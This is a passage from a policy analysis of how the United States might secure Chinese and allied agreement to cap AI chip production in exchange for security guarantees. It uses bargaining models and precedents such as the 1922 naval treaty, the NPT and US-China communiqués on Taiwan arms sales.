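| Other compensation to the producer (m = 2) | 3 | 3 | Gap just closes |
| Payment to China (p = 2) | 4 | 4 | Gap just closes |
| Restraint on the ally (r = 2) | 4 | 4 | Gap just closes |
| Less harmful guarantee (h = 1) | 4 | 6 | Any s from 4 to 6 works |

Smaller changes can also be combined. With m = 1 and p = 1, both limits meet at 3.5. Reducing h is especially effective, since a fall from 2 to 1.5 closes the gap. With h = 1, the gap more than closes, and the parties would then argue over the surplus, because the producer would want six units and China would want four.

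Two units of m and two units of p may not be equally hard for Washington to provide. Washington might easily offer Taiwanese firms better market access but find it politically impossible to sell China better chips. Some benefits to China could also defeat their purpose. Jervis points out that giving a rival a benefit can be worthwhile because it makes cooperation more likely, provided that it does not make the rival more dangerous later. A large delivery of AI accelerators would make China more dangerous.

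In the example, restraint is a fixed benefit, but it might grow with the guarantee. If each unit of s brought China half a unit of restraint, the net harm per unit would fall from 2 to 1.5, which is again just enough. If each unit brought more than two units of restraint, China would prefer a larger guarantee to a smaller one. That would be a strong form of the mechanism Cha describes, and Taiwan today seems far from it because its government is not planning any invasion.

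With three producers, the harms to China add up. Suppose Seoul and Tokyo each needed one unit of guarantee, and each of those units harmed China by 1. Taipei still needs four units, each of which harms China by 2. The total harm is 10, which exceeds China's gain of 6 from the cap. If Washington compensated Taipei entirely in other ways (m = 8), the harm would fall to 2 and China would join. Each producer could also use its veto to demand more than it would lose from the cap. As Jervis observes, a government that visibly needs a deal encourages the others to demand more.

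Only new guarantees count towards s. Suppose Washington offered Taipei a package of four units but had already planned to provide three of them. Taipei would get those three whether or not it accepted the cap. By accepting, it would gain one extra unit, worth 2, but lose 8 from the cap, so it would do better to refuse. The three planned units would harm Beijing in either case, so they should not affect its decision. In practice, if Washington announced all four units together, Beijing might blame the whole package on the cap, and Washington would have antagonised China without giving Taiwan enough reason to join.

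US support for Taiwan without a cap is hard to predict, and expectations about it change. If Taiwan expected that support to shrink, a promise to keep it at today's level would give Taiwan more than it expected, even without new weapons. The promise would also leave China worse off, since China would have benefited from the decline. The United States could make its offer look larger by threatening to withhold support it had planned to give, but its other allies would notice.

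### Thresholds, bluffing and broken promises

Harm may not rise smoothly with the size of the guarantee. Beijing might tolerate a series of arms sales but not a formal promise to defend Taiwan. Suppose h = 1, but China suffers an additional harm of 5 once s reaches 4, the level that represents such a promise. China is still better off joining the cap when s is below 4, but at 4 the total harm is 9, which exceeds the gain of 6.

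A little money might solve this problem. With m = 1, the producer needs only 3.5 units of guarantee, which is below the threshold. But the guarantee's value to Taipei may also jump at that threshold. If anything short of a formal promise were worth only 1 per unit to Taipei, other compensation would have to cover more than half the cost of the cap.

A US promise to defend Taiwan is arguably divisible, even though it looks all-or-nothing, because strategic ambiguity already gives Taiwan part of one. Fearon doubts that many issues are indivisible by nature and thinks domestic politics usually makes them seem so. Powell (2006) argues that apparently indivisible issues are really commitment problems, in which both sides would accept some bargain but one would later have an incentive to break it.

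Washington also does not know h, and Beijing has reason to exaggerate it. If h is really 1 and there is no threshold, China would accept four units without any payment and still gain 2 overall. If Beijing could convince Washington that h is 2, Washington would believe it had to add a payment of 2. Exaggerating would be risky for Beijing, because Washington might decide the payment was too large and drop the cap. The producers could exaggerate c in the same way.

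Fearon shows why asking a government how strongly it objects does not help. If protesting has no consequences for the government, one that minds a little will protest as loudly as one that minds a lot. An action is more informative if a government with a weaker objection would have found it too burdensome. His examples include mobilising troops and making public commitments that would hurt leaders at home if they backed down. A trade embargo that hurt Chinese companies would therefore be better evidence of h than a foreign ministry statement. Even an embargo would be imperfect evidence, because Beijing might accept heavy losses over one arms sale to discourage later ones.

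Ignoring all protests that are easy to make would also be dangerous. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin because the Germans knew that Russia would have said much the same thing if it had been bluffing.

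Even an honest agreement might not last. Jervis notes that governments "cannot bind themselves and their successors", since leaders change and so do their minds. A future American president could abandon a promise to Taiwan, or extend it in ways an earlier president had assured Beijing the United States never would. The producer would therefore discount the guarantee. If Taipei gave it only a 50% chance of surviving, and a lapsed guarantee was worth nothing, *a* would fall from 2 to 1 and Taipei would need eight units instead of four.

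Fearon's commitment problem is harder to solve, because it arises even if the same leaders stay in office with the same aims. Taipei can refuse to sign before the cap takes effect, but once it has limited its output, it may matter less to Washington and have less leverage to make it keep its promises. China could accept relief from export controls while its memory makers were still catching up, then leave the cap once they had caught up. Washington would foresee this and might refuse to grant the relief.

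The period between announcing a guarantee and delivering it could be dangerous in itself. In Fearon's model, a state whose military position is about to worsen may attack immediately, because it fears the terms it will have to accept later. Let w₁ be the other side's chance of winning a war now and w₂ its chance next year. Let d be the weight the declining state gives to next year compared with this year, and k its cost of fighting, where control of everything in dispute is worth 1 a year. The declining state attacks if:

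d·w₂ − w₁ > k(1 − d)²

Suppose that d = 0.9 and k = 5, so that a war would do China harm equal to half the total value of everything in dispute, now and in the future. If American weapons would raise Taiwan's chance of winning from 40% to 50%, China is indifferent between attacking and waiting. If they would raise it to 60%, China does better by attacking before they arrive. These numbers are again only illustrative, and the model assumes that the strengthened side will use its advantage as fully as it can. Fearon thinks the motive to attack before a rival grows stronger usually contributes to war alongside other causes.

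Gradual delivery would reduce the danger, because the balance would never shift far in a single year. Jervis recommends dividing a large exchange into many small ones so that each party can check that the other has kept its side, and neither loses much if the other cheats.

A cap might also ease a commitment problem. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by limiting the sources of its new strength, and a cap on AI chips could do this. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. If that is right, a cap could reduce the risk of war over AI, but the weapons provided in exchange for it could increase the risk of war over Taiwan.

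### What researchers could estimate

The producer's cost, c, is the easiest quantity to estimate, at least in part. Company accounts and industry forecasts give a fair idea of how much revenue Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese firms would lose under a given ceiling. The loss of whatever protection Taiwan's chip industry provides is much harder to estimate. Surveys about trust in the United States and the amounts that Japan and South Korea already pay towards American bases could help analysts estimate a. The terms of an agreement would set m and p, though analysts would still have to estimate what each was worth to the recipient.

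Forecasts of chip output help estimate the part of b that comes from slowing the American build-up. Public statements by Chinese leaders are weak evidence of the part that comes from safety. New arms sales and deployments are visible, but estimating s also requires guessing what Washington would have done otherwise. Restraint is even harder to measure, because successful restraint leaves no event to observe and records of private American pressure on allies often become public only decades later.

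The best evidence for h is how Beijing has responded to earlier arms sales, deployments and promises, and how much it gave up to do so. If it consistently reacted less strongly to one kind of support than to another, that would indicate the first is less harmful to it, and a sudden jump in its reactions would suggest a threshold. However, China did not stand to gain a chip cap in any of those cases. Its past reactions can help rank the guarantees by how much it minds them, but they cannot establish how large a guarantee it would accept in exchange for a cap it wanted.

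## Earlier arms limits and the alliances around them

Rivals handled each other's alliances differently in two earlier arms agreements. In 1922 the main naval powers capped their battleships, ended an alliance between Britain and Japan, and stopped building bases across much of the Pacific. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union completed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, while American alliances in Europe continued much as before.

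### Battleships and Pacific bases

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were in a naval arms race that strained their budgets. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened a conference in Washington by proposing a plan to stop it. Under the plan, the three countries would build no battleships for ten years, scrap those under construction, and keep their fleets at a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6, with Japan's the smallest.

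The Japanese navy wanted 70% of American naval strength. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), its planners thought they needed at least that much to win a war in the western Pacific, close to their own ports. The US Navy had made much the same calculation, so the Americans held out for 60%. This was close to a pure security dilemma, since a ratio that made one navy confident of winning would make the other expect to lose.

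The two sides resolved this by bargaining over bases as well as ships. American officials checked the minutes in 1936, and one of them, Robert Pell, recorded what they found in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kato Tomosaburo, the Japanese navy minister and chief delegate, had told Hughes that he still believed in 70% and needed some way to justify 60% to the Japanese public. He said that news of American fortifications in the Pacific always alarmed the Japanese, and that it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. In return, Japan would leave some of its own islands unfortified, including Formosa (Taiwan), which it had ruled since 1895.

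Hughes doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own territory. He distinguished a naval base, which could support an attack, from purely defensive fortifications, much as Jervis would decades later. He also suggested letting either country fortify after giving notice, with the other then free to abandon the whole naval agreement. He eventually considered a freeze, provided it applied to everyone and Japan accepted the rest of the American package.

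The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, or 60% as much. Under Article XIX, the three governments promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the listed territories, add repair facilities for their fleets there, or strengthen coastal defences, though they could replace worn-out equipment. The list included Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Formosa, but not Hawaii, which Kato had wanted to include.

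The freeze was valuable to Japan because a US fleet operating far from home would need somewhere to refuel and repair. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the freeze left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller navy. Hughes gave up little, because he expected Congress to refuse to fund big bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. In exchange, Japan accepted a ratio it had called inadequate.

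China's position under a chip cap would resemble Japan's in 1921. It would have to accept a smaller share than a distant rival while worrying about that rival's forces near its coast. Japan accepted three ships to America's five in return for a limit on American bases. A cap agreed in exchange for American deployments would give China a far worse ratio than Japan's and put more American forces in the region. Japan's case suggests that Beijing might instead ask for a limit on those forces as a condition of joining.

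### An alliance gives way to consultation

Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902. Many American officials disliked the alliance because they saw Japan as their most likely enemy in the Pacific and feared that Britain might have to take Japan's side. The United States was in something like China's position today, facing an alliance between a rival and another great power while being asked to limit its own arms.

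At the Washington Conference in December 1921, the United States, Britain, Japan and France signed the Four-Power Treaty, printed in the National Library of New Zealand's *The Pacific Treaty* (1921). They agreed to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific and to hold a joint conference on any dispute between them that ordinary diplomacy could not settle. If an outside power threatened those possessions, they would "communicate with one another fully and frankly" about what to do. Article IV, which Directory and Chronicle's *Washington Conference Resolutions, 1921* (1922) reprints, ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance once the treaty took effect.

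The new four-power treaty did not require any member to fight for another. In his official report, now in the National Library of New Zealand, New Zealand's delegate called it a treaty of consultation and not of armed alliance. A supplementary agreement, published as the State Department's *Treaty Series No. 670* (1922), confirmed that the islands covered by the treaty included Formosa. Japan thus exchanged a British promise of military help for a promise by four powers to consult one another, though Kato told Hughes that the new treaty would help him win support at home for the naval limits.

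Britain could give up its alliance with Japan fairly easily. It had made the alliance to counter Russia and later found it useful against Germany, but in 1921 neither country threatened Britain in Asia. New Zealand's delegate wrote that the alliance had outlived its purpose, though London was reluctant to drop it outright. The American alliances with Japan and South Korea still serve their purpose. China and North Korea both have nuclear weapons, and Tokyo and Seoul would be very unlikely to accept a promise of consultation in place of American troops.

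France provides a more direct precedent for what Taiwan might ask for in return for a cap on AI chips. The conference was also supposed to discuss armies, but the French delegation refused any limit on its land forces unless the United States and Britain guaranteed French security along the Rhine, according to an early account published by the U.S. Naval Institute. France had reason to insist, because in 1919 it had accepted weaker terms against Germany in return for an Anglo-American promise of protection, and the promise lapsed when the US Senate failed to ratify the American part.

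France refused to limit its army without a guarantee, and the United States and Britain would not provide one, so the conference limited only navies. This suggests that a government asked to give up something that protects it may demand an ally's protection in return. It also shows why a promise from a president alone might not satisfy Taiwan.

### How the naval settlement ended

Kato had silenced strong protests from naval officers in his own delegation. He argued that Japan needed good relations with the United States and could not afford a naval arms race. He died in 1923, and by 1930 his opponents in the navy were openly challenging the limits. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and walked out of a naval conference in London in January 1936. In February 1936, rebellious soldiers murdered Takahashi Korekiyo, who had been prime minister when Japan signed the treaty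 and had later resisted higher military spending as finance minister.

Later that year Britain proposed keeping Article XIX as a separate agreement. The Americans refused, although they would have given up little by agreeing. They had no plans to fortify the Philippines, which their own generals considered indefensible. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, described the freeze on fortifications as part of a larger settlement that Japan had already broken. His colleagues saw it as a concession to Japan in exchange for the rest of that settlement, and did not want to continue it with nothing in return.

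Linking the limits on bases to the limits on navies made the settlement possible, but it also meant that they ended together. If China left a chip cap, Washington could likewise cancel its promises to China about deployments, but it could hardly take back missiles it had already delivered to Taiwan. Beijing would have reason to consider this before signing.

### The joint nuclear force

The United States began stationing nuclear bombs in Europe in 1954, according to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025). Some were in West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons of its own and had promised not to make any on its territory. Allied crews trained to deliver some of the American weapons in a war, but only the American president could release them.

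Officials in Washington feared that West Germany would eventually want its own nuclear weapons. In 1963 they promoted a Multilateral Force of about 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews drawn from several NATO countries and joint ownership of the weapons. The United States would at first keep a veto over firing them. Supporters hoped this share in nuclear defence would be enough to satisfy the West Germans.

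Moscow saw the force as the beginning of a West German bomb. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the force also stood in the way of a treaty President Johnson wanted against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk in September 1966 that putting Americans and Britons in the crew alongside West Germans made no real difference. According to the Soviet summary of their talks, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), Rusk replied that the United States had its own reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons, and he asked the Soviets to leave that remark out of the official record.

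By then the United States was unlikely to build the joint force it was giving up, as had been true of the Pacific bases. Johnson had stopped pressing the allies to accept the force at the end of 1964, and few of them wanted it. In March 1967, American officials explained in a document held by the National Security Archive that only West Germany and possibly Italy had wanted to keep the option open. The officials had concluded that the alliance would be better off with a treaty and no joint force than with neither.

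West Germany did gain a say in nuclear planning, though not ownership of any missiles. In December 1966 NATO created a Nuclear Planning Group, in which West German ministers could discuss with the Americans how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. The idea grew out of a committee that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, proposed in 1965.

### Wording that both sides could sign

The Soviet Union wanted nuclear states to promise not to transfer weapons to non-nuclear countries or to military alliances. The Americans offered a ban on transfers to non-nuclear countries, directly or through an alliance. Gromyko objected that an alliance could still own weapons collectively without any one member controlling them. Rusk thought the two governments already agreed on 99% of the problem and complained of "theological rhetoric" about words such as access and joint control.

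The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty settled the question of nuclear sharing within alliances without mentioning alliances. In Article I, each nuclear state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". This ruled out NATO's proposed Multilateral Force, because an alliance would be a recipient. In Article II, the other members promise not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, and not to make their own. Neither article mentions joint planning, training allied crews, or keeping American bombs in Europe under American guard.

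The United States told its allies that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed whatever it did not prohibit. In written answers to their questions in April 1967, reprinted in Alberque (2017), it argued that stationing nuclear bombs in Europe transferred nothing unless NATO decided to go to war, at which point the treaty would no longer apply.

Historians disagree about how far Moscow accepted the American interpretation that the NPT allowed NATO's nuclear sharing. According to the summary of *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, Ifri, 2017), the two superpowers worked closely to make the treaty's text compatible with NATO's arrangements. *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (PIR Center, 2025) finds no explicit Soviet agreement in the archives, but describes a tacit understanding that challenging the American interpretation in public would endanger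 the deal. Either account can explain why the Soviet Union signed while American bombs were still in West Germany.

The ambiguity later led to disputes. In 2015 Russia accused the United States and its allies of breaking the treaty, and it has since cited NATO's practice to defend its own nuclear arrangements with Belarus. A 2025 Pacific Forum paper disputes a Chinese report that makes a similar complaint about NATO. Vague wording about American forces in Asia might likewise make it easier for Beijing to sign a chip cap, but also give it grounds for complaint if relations worsened.

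### Why Moscow could accept protection but not shared control

The table sets out the main ways of defending West Germany with nuclear weapons and how Moscow treated each one.

| Arrangement | Who could order a launch | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| American pledge and troops | US president | Lived with it |
| American bombs for allied crews | US president, with the host country's cooperation | Drafted language that could have banned it, then signed a treaty that did not mention it |
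| Joint planning committee | US president | Attacked it in 1965, then signed after NATO had created one |
| Multilateral Force | The members jointly, at first with a US veto | Opposed it until Washington gave it up |
| Independent West German force | West German government | The outcome it most wanted to prevent |

American protection gave West Germany less reason to build a bomb, which suited Moscow. In *Soviet Conditions about Western Nuclear Arrangements for a Nondissemination Treaty* (1965), Thomas Hughes, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, judged that Moscow would see West German participation in a controlled alliance arrangement as a "lesser evil" than an independent German force. According to another document in the National Security Archive, William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, used the same argument with the Soviets, telling them that without a treaty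 other countries would go nuclear and West Germany would come under stronger pressure to follow.

Control over nuclear weapons explains much of the difference between the guarantee and the joint force. The American president could already launch a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so a promise to use that power for West Germany didn't give anyone else control over the weapons. The Multilateral Force might have, especially if Washington later gave up its veto. Soviet officials remained alert to this possibility even after the force had faded. The National Security Archive's *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Other Arms Control Matters* (1967) records that in January 1967 a Soviet diplomat invited an American official to lunch because newspapers had reported that West Germany hoped to join a future European nuclear force.

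The American guarantee to West Germany also predated the treaty talks. US troops and nuclear weapons were already there, and Moscow could not have removed them by refusing to sign, so they did not add to the harm it would suffer by joining. The Soviet government had to choose between a protected West Germany without nuclear weapons and a protected West Germany that might acquire them.

Thomas Hughes also thought that in 1965 Moscow cared more about using the treaty talks to divide NATO than about reaching an agreement. Soviet demands were broad enough to rule out some existing arrangements in NATO and even in Moscow's own alliance, the Warsaw Pact. Hughes predicted that Moscow would "accept what it cannot change" once NATO had settled its internal arguments. Moscow largely did so with the planning committee, which a Soviet negotiator had wanted the treaty to forbid.

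This makes Soviet protests a poor guide to what Moscow would eventually accept. Its objection to the Multilateral Force looks more genuine, since Gromyko pressed it in confidential talks as well as in public. But NATO never built the force, so no one knows whether Moscow would have accepted that too.

The West German case suggests that China might accept a US guarantee as part of a chip cap if the guarantee was already in place, left Washington in control, and kept an ally from doing something China feared more. A new missile base or a new promise to Taiwan would meet few of these conditions. Japan and South Korea are closer to West Germany because both could build nuclear weapons and have long-standing American guarantees.

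### Pressure on allies and a promise to everyone else

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argues that the United States secured West German nuclear restraint partly by threatening to withdraw its protection, as well as by providing it. West Germany depended on American troops and could not risk losing them, so Washington could use the existing guarantee as leverage. West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

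South Korea and Taiwan, both now chip producers, each gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme under American pressure. South Korea had begun its programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops. Washington forced Taiwan to close its main facilities in 1988, eight years after the American defence treaty had ended. Taiwan's continued dependence on American arms and goodwill seems to have been enough to make it comply. The United States might therefore get its allies to accept a chip cap partly by pressing them, without offering a new guarantee that Beijing could object to. But an ally that gives in under pressure may stop cooperating when the pressure eases.

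Rusk told Gromyko in 1966 that some governments outside the alliances would not sign a nonproliferation treaty unless they received protection against nuclear attack. The most important of these was India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962 and seen China test a nuclear bomb in 1964.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union answered with Security Council Resolution 255, adopted in June 1968 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. It recognises that a nuclear attack or threat against a non-nuclear state would require the Council to act immediately. It also welcomes the intention of certain states to help any non-nuclear treaty member attacked or threatened in this way. The three governments made matching declarations.

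Rivals could easily support the resolution because it did not strengthen one side against the other, but it offered weak protection. Any permanent member of the Council could veto action, including action against itself, and no country had promised specific forces or a specific response. India abstained and never signed the treaty.

A similar pledge over chips would face an extra difficulty because Beijing, the power that Taiwan fears, now has a seat and a veto on the Security Council. In 1968 Beijing was the nuclear power that India feared, but the government on Taiwan still held China's seat and voted for the resolution.

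### What larger samples show

Political scientists have tested parts of this bargain on many more cases. Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, including failed ones, which lists of treaties leave out. Poast compared negotiations in which one side offered trade concessions with otherwise similar ones in which nobody did. The offers substantially raised the chance of agreement.

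This is encouraging for the American half of the bargain, since it suggests that governments do trade economic favours for security commitments. It has little bearing on the Chinese half, because the negotiations Poast studied were between prospective allies, and the country they were allying against had no veto. Those governments also used trade to help win an alliance, whereas Washington would use an alliance to win limits on an industry.

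In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber asked whether security guarantees stop countries from seeking nuclear weapons. They modelled how long countries went, between 1945 and 2000, before exploring, pursuing or acquiring a bomb, and added a case study of South Korea. They found that countries with a guarantee from a nuclear power were significantly less likely to move towards a bomb.

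Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) gives reason for caution. Bell tested many proposed causes and found that few held up when he changed the statistical model or used it to predict cases it had not been fitted to. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can decide whether a factor appears to matter.

Studies of conflict bear more directly on whether a new guarantee would make Asia safer. In *Defense Pacts* (2011), Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds used data on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2001 to estimate the chance that one would start a military dispute with the other in a given year. Countries with defence pacts were less likely to become targets. They were no more likely to start disputes themselves, which counts against the fear that protection makes allies reckless.

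Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged this in *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015). They compared the same countries before and after they formed alliances, and found little sign that new pacts prevented disputes. In the pre-nuclear era, conflict tended to increase after new alliances formed. This before-and-after comparison fits the Taiwan question more closely, because a security inducement would be a new commitment and Beijing would react to the change.

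The two sides continued the argument in the *Journal of Politics* in 2017. Leeds and Johnson replied that a before-and-after comparison is a poor test of deterrence, since governments often form alliances because they expect trouble. They said better-designed tests still supported the view that defence pacts deter. Kenwick and Vasquez answered that this result depended too much on choices about the data and the period. The exchange did not settle the matter, and neither side's average is a good guide to the effect of a promise to Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory.

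*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, 2014) compares the effects of formal alliances and nuclear deployments, using data from 1950 to 2000. Countries formally allied with a nuclear power faced fewer military challenges, but hosting that power's nuclear weapons brought no detectable further benefit. If that also holds for East Asia, Washington could avoid some of the deployments that alarm Beijing most without leaving its allies much less safe. However, the finding concerns nuclear weapons and may not apply to the missiles and mines that could stop an invasion of Taiwan.

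### Why the comparisons can mislead

Governments do not give guarantees at random, which creates a selection effect. In a hypothetical group of 500 countries, 100 face a serious threat. Half of those 100 get a defence pact, which cuts their yearly risk of attack from 4% to 2%. The 400 safe countries have no pact and a yearly risk of 0.5%.

In an average year, one of the 50 protected countries (2%) and four of the other 450 (about 0.9%) are attacked. A researcher who compared only these rates would conclude that pacts more than double the risk of attack, although in this example they halve it.

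The opposite bias can arise if the United States prefers to protect governments that would have stayed non-nuclear anyway, because a guarantee will then seem to prevent weapons programmes that were never likely. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing countries that face similar threats, but they cannot measure everything a government knew when it chose its allies.

Selection bias also affects the two arms treaties, which are well known because governments completed them. In both cases Washington could give up something that the rival disliked and that Congress or the allies hardly wanted. Other talks may have ended early, or never started, because the main obstacle was an alliance that nobody would loosen. The French refusal in 1921 is a rare recorded example of such a failure. The two successes therefore cannot show how often a bargain of this kind works.

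### Where chips differ

The 1922 naval treaty saved its members money because battleships strained their budgets. Takahashi told the Japanese parliament that the conference would let Japan cut military spending and save a little for the future. A cap on AI accelerators would instead reduce the sales of some of the most valuable companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so the producers would need compensation that the naval treaty's members did not.

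The nuclear treaty also required little sacrifice from most allies, since they gave up only weapons they did not have. They could keep their civilian nuclear industries, and Article IV promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. West Germany and Japan still worried that inspectors would steal commercial secrets or hold back their companies, and each took more than five years to ratify after signing. If inspection alone caused that much delay, governments could bargain much harder over a chip cap, which would limit production itself.

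A limit on one product can also move the competition elsewhere. The naval treaty set no ceiling on the number of cruisers, and the powers soon began racing to build them. Chipmakers might likewise shift to processors just outside the definition of an AI accelerator, which would reduce their losses but make the cap less useful.

The largest difference is that Beijing claims Taiwan. In the 1960s Moscow wanted to keep West Germany weak and without nuclear weapons, and it could tolerate a West German state under American protection because it did not claim that state's territory.

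## How Beijing has responded to US support for Taiwan

Beijing objects to every form of American support for Taiwan, but it has often kept cooperating with Washington. Which cooperation it gave up in protest and which it kept gives some idea of h, the harm it sees in each form of support.

### What Beijing accepted in 1979 and 1982

President Nixon visited China in 1972, but the two governments did not open full diplomatic relations until January 1979. Beijing had required the United States to break off relations with Taipei, withdraw its troops from Taiwan and end the 1954 defence treaty. President Carter accepted all three conditions in December 1978, and the treaty lapsed about a year later, after the required notice period.

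The wait hurt China, which wanted American support against the Soviet Union. If Beijing had minded the treaty only a little, it would probably have settled sooner. But Washington also caused some of the delay, because the Watergate scandal and Taiwan's supporters in Congress made it difficult to break with Taipei.

Beijing was more flexible about arms sales to Taiwan. Carter agreed to pause new sales for a year but insisted on resuming them afterwards. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, objected but opened relations anyway. The *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique* (1982), which the two governments issued three years later and the American Institute in Taiwan reproduces, records that they had left arms sales unsettled and that China had promised to raise the issue again. Beijing therefore made ending the US treaty to defend Taiwan a condition of opening relations, but did not require an end to arms sales.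 This fits the kind of threshold in the bargaining model.

Deng raised the issue again in May 1982, when he asked President Reagan to commit to ending arms sales to Taiwan within a fixed period. Reagan had reason to take the request seriously, because China had downgraded its relations with the Netherlands the year before, after the Dutch government allowed a sale of two submarines to Taiwan. (China restored relations in 1984, once the Dutch had promised to sell Taiwan no more arms.) Reagan still refused to set a date. Declassified cables published by the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy in Taipei, show that his officials thought Beijing might reject the US offer and expected worse relations if it did.

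Beijing accepted the offer in the communiqué of 17 August 1982. In it, Washington stated that its arms sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, "leading, over a period of time, to a final resolution". James Lilley, who headed the American Institute in Taiwan at the time, later recalled that the Chinese negotiators had dropped all mention of ending the sales, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2012). Lilley had opposed concessions to Beijing, and the article is sympathetic to his side, but the cables support him on the main point, that Beijing demanded an end date and signed without one.

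At the same time, Washington was offering Taipei weapons and political assurances. In the July cable, it instructed Lilley to tell Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, that Taiwan could go on co-producing F-5E fighters and that the first 23 of 66 second-hand F-104G fighters would soon follow. In August Washington added what became known as the Six Assurances. It said it had not agreed to set an end date for arms sales, to consult Beijing about them, or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act, and that it had not changed its position on sovereignty over Taiwan. It also said it would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing or press Taipei to negotiate.

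In 1982, Washington promised Beijing a limit on arms sales to Taiwan and offered Taipei weapons and assurances within the same few weeks. This is the closest it has come to the bargain a chip cap would need. The arrangement worked partly because the weapons stayed within the existing level of sales. China was also much weaker then than it is now and still worried about the Soviet Union, so it may not accept terms as favorable to Washington today.

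The two governments also read the communiqué differently. On the day of its release, Reagan wrote in an internal memo that American willingness to reduce arms sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and that the US would maintain Taiwan's ability to defend itself relative to China. By that reading, a Chinese military build-up justifies larger sales. The Trump administration declassified the memo in 2019 to emphasise this link, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). China treats the communiqué as a promise to sell less, and considered that promise broken in 1992, when President George H. W. Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters.

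The dispute over the 1982 US-China communiqué continues. Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, sources briefed on the plans expected him to cite it in pressing President Trump to halt US arms sales to Taiwan, possibly during a visit to the US National Archives, according to AsiaOne's *Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (2026). Loose wording made the communiqué easier to sign but its meaning harder to agree on later, as with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The dispute would give Beijing a reason to doubt any new American promise to limit support for Taiwan.

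### Cooperation that Beijing suspended

US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei in August 2022. China responded with military exercises in six zones around Taiwan, and its officials told state media that missiles had flown over the island. OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022) describes the reaction as unusually strong. Beijing also cut off cooperation with the United States in eight areas, listed in its Foreign Ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). Most of that cooperation has since resumed.

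| What Beijing cancelled or suspended in August 2022 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Climate talks | Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume them in November 2022 |
| Defence policy talks | Resumed in January 2024 |
| Talks on military safety at sea | Resumed in April 2024 |
| Talks between regional commanders | Commanders spoke in September 2024 |
| Work against illegal drugs | A joint working group began in January 2024 |
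| Return of illegal immigrants | Running again by 2024 |
| Work against transnational crime | At least some running again by 2026, on online fraud |
| Legal help in criminal cases | No clear public date for a full return |

The climate talks resumed after three months, even though Washington had announced another $1.1 billion of arms for Taiwan in September. The military channels took 17 to 25 months to resume. Beijing did not get a promise that future Speakers would stay away from Taipei, but its response may have had some effect, since Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California the next year instead of going to the island.

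The eight measures are fairly weak evidence of how much the visit harmed China, because Beijing probably gave up little by taking them. It withheld cooperation that American officials had been asking for, including help with drugs and migrants, and military talks that could prevent an accident at sea. China kept its trade with the United States, which would have been much more expensive to give up.

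Beijing reacted more sharply to Pelosi's visit than it has to most arms sales, though she brought no weapons and made no new promise to defend Taiwan. It seems to object to public signs that Americans treat Taiwan as a country at least as much as it objects to US arms sales. If so, quietly delivering weapons might do less political harm than an American president publicly guaranteeing the island's safety, even if the weapons did far more to stop an invasion.

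A second break in talks came in July 2024, when Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that China would hold off on another round of nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese and American officials had met for such talks on 6 November 2023, and Washington wanted to meet again. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four government-to-government arms packages that the United States had approved since that meeting, worth $300 million, $75 million, $300 million and $360 million, or just over $1 billion in total. Congress had also provided $2 billion that Taiwan could use for weapons.

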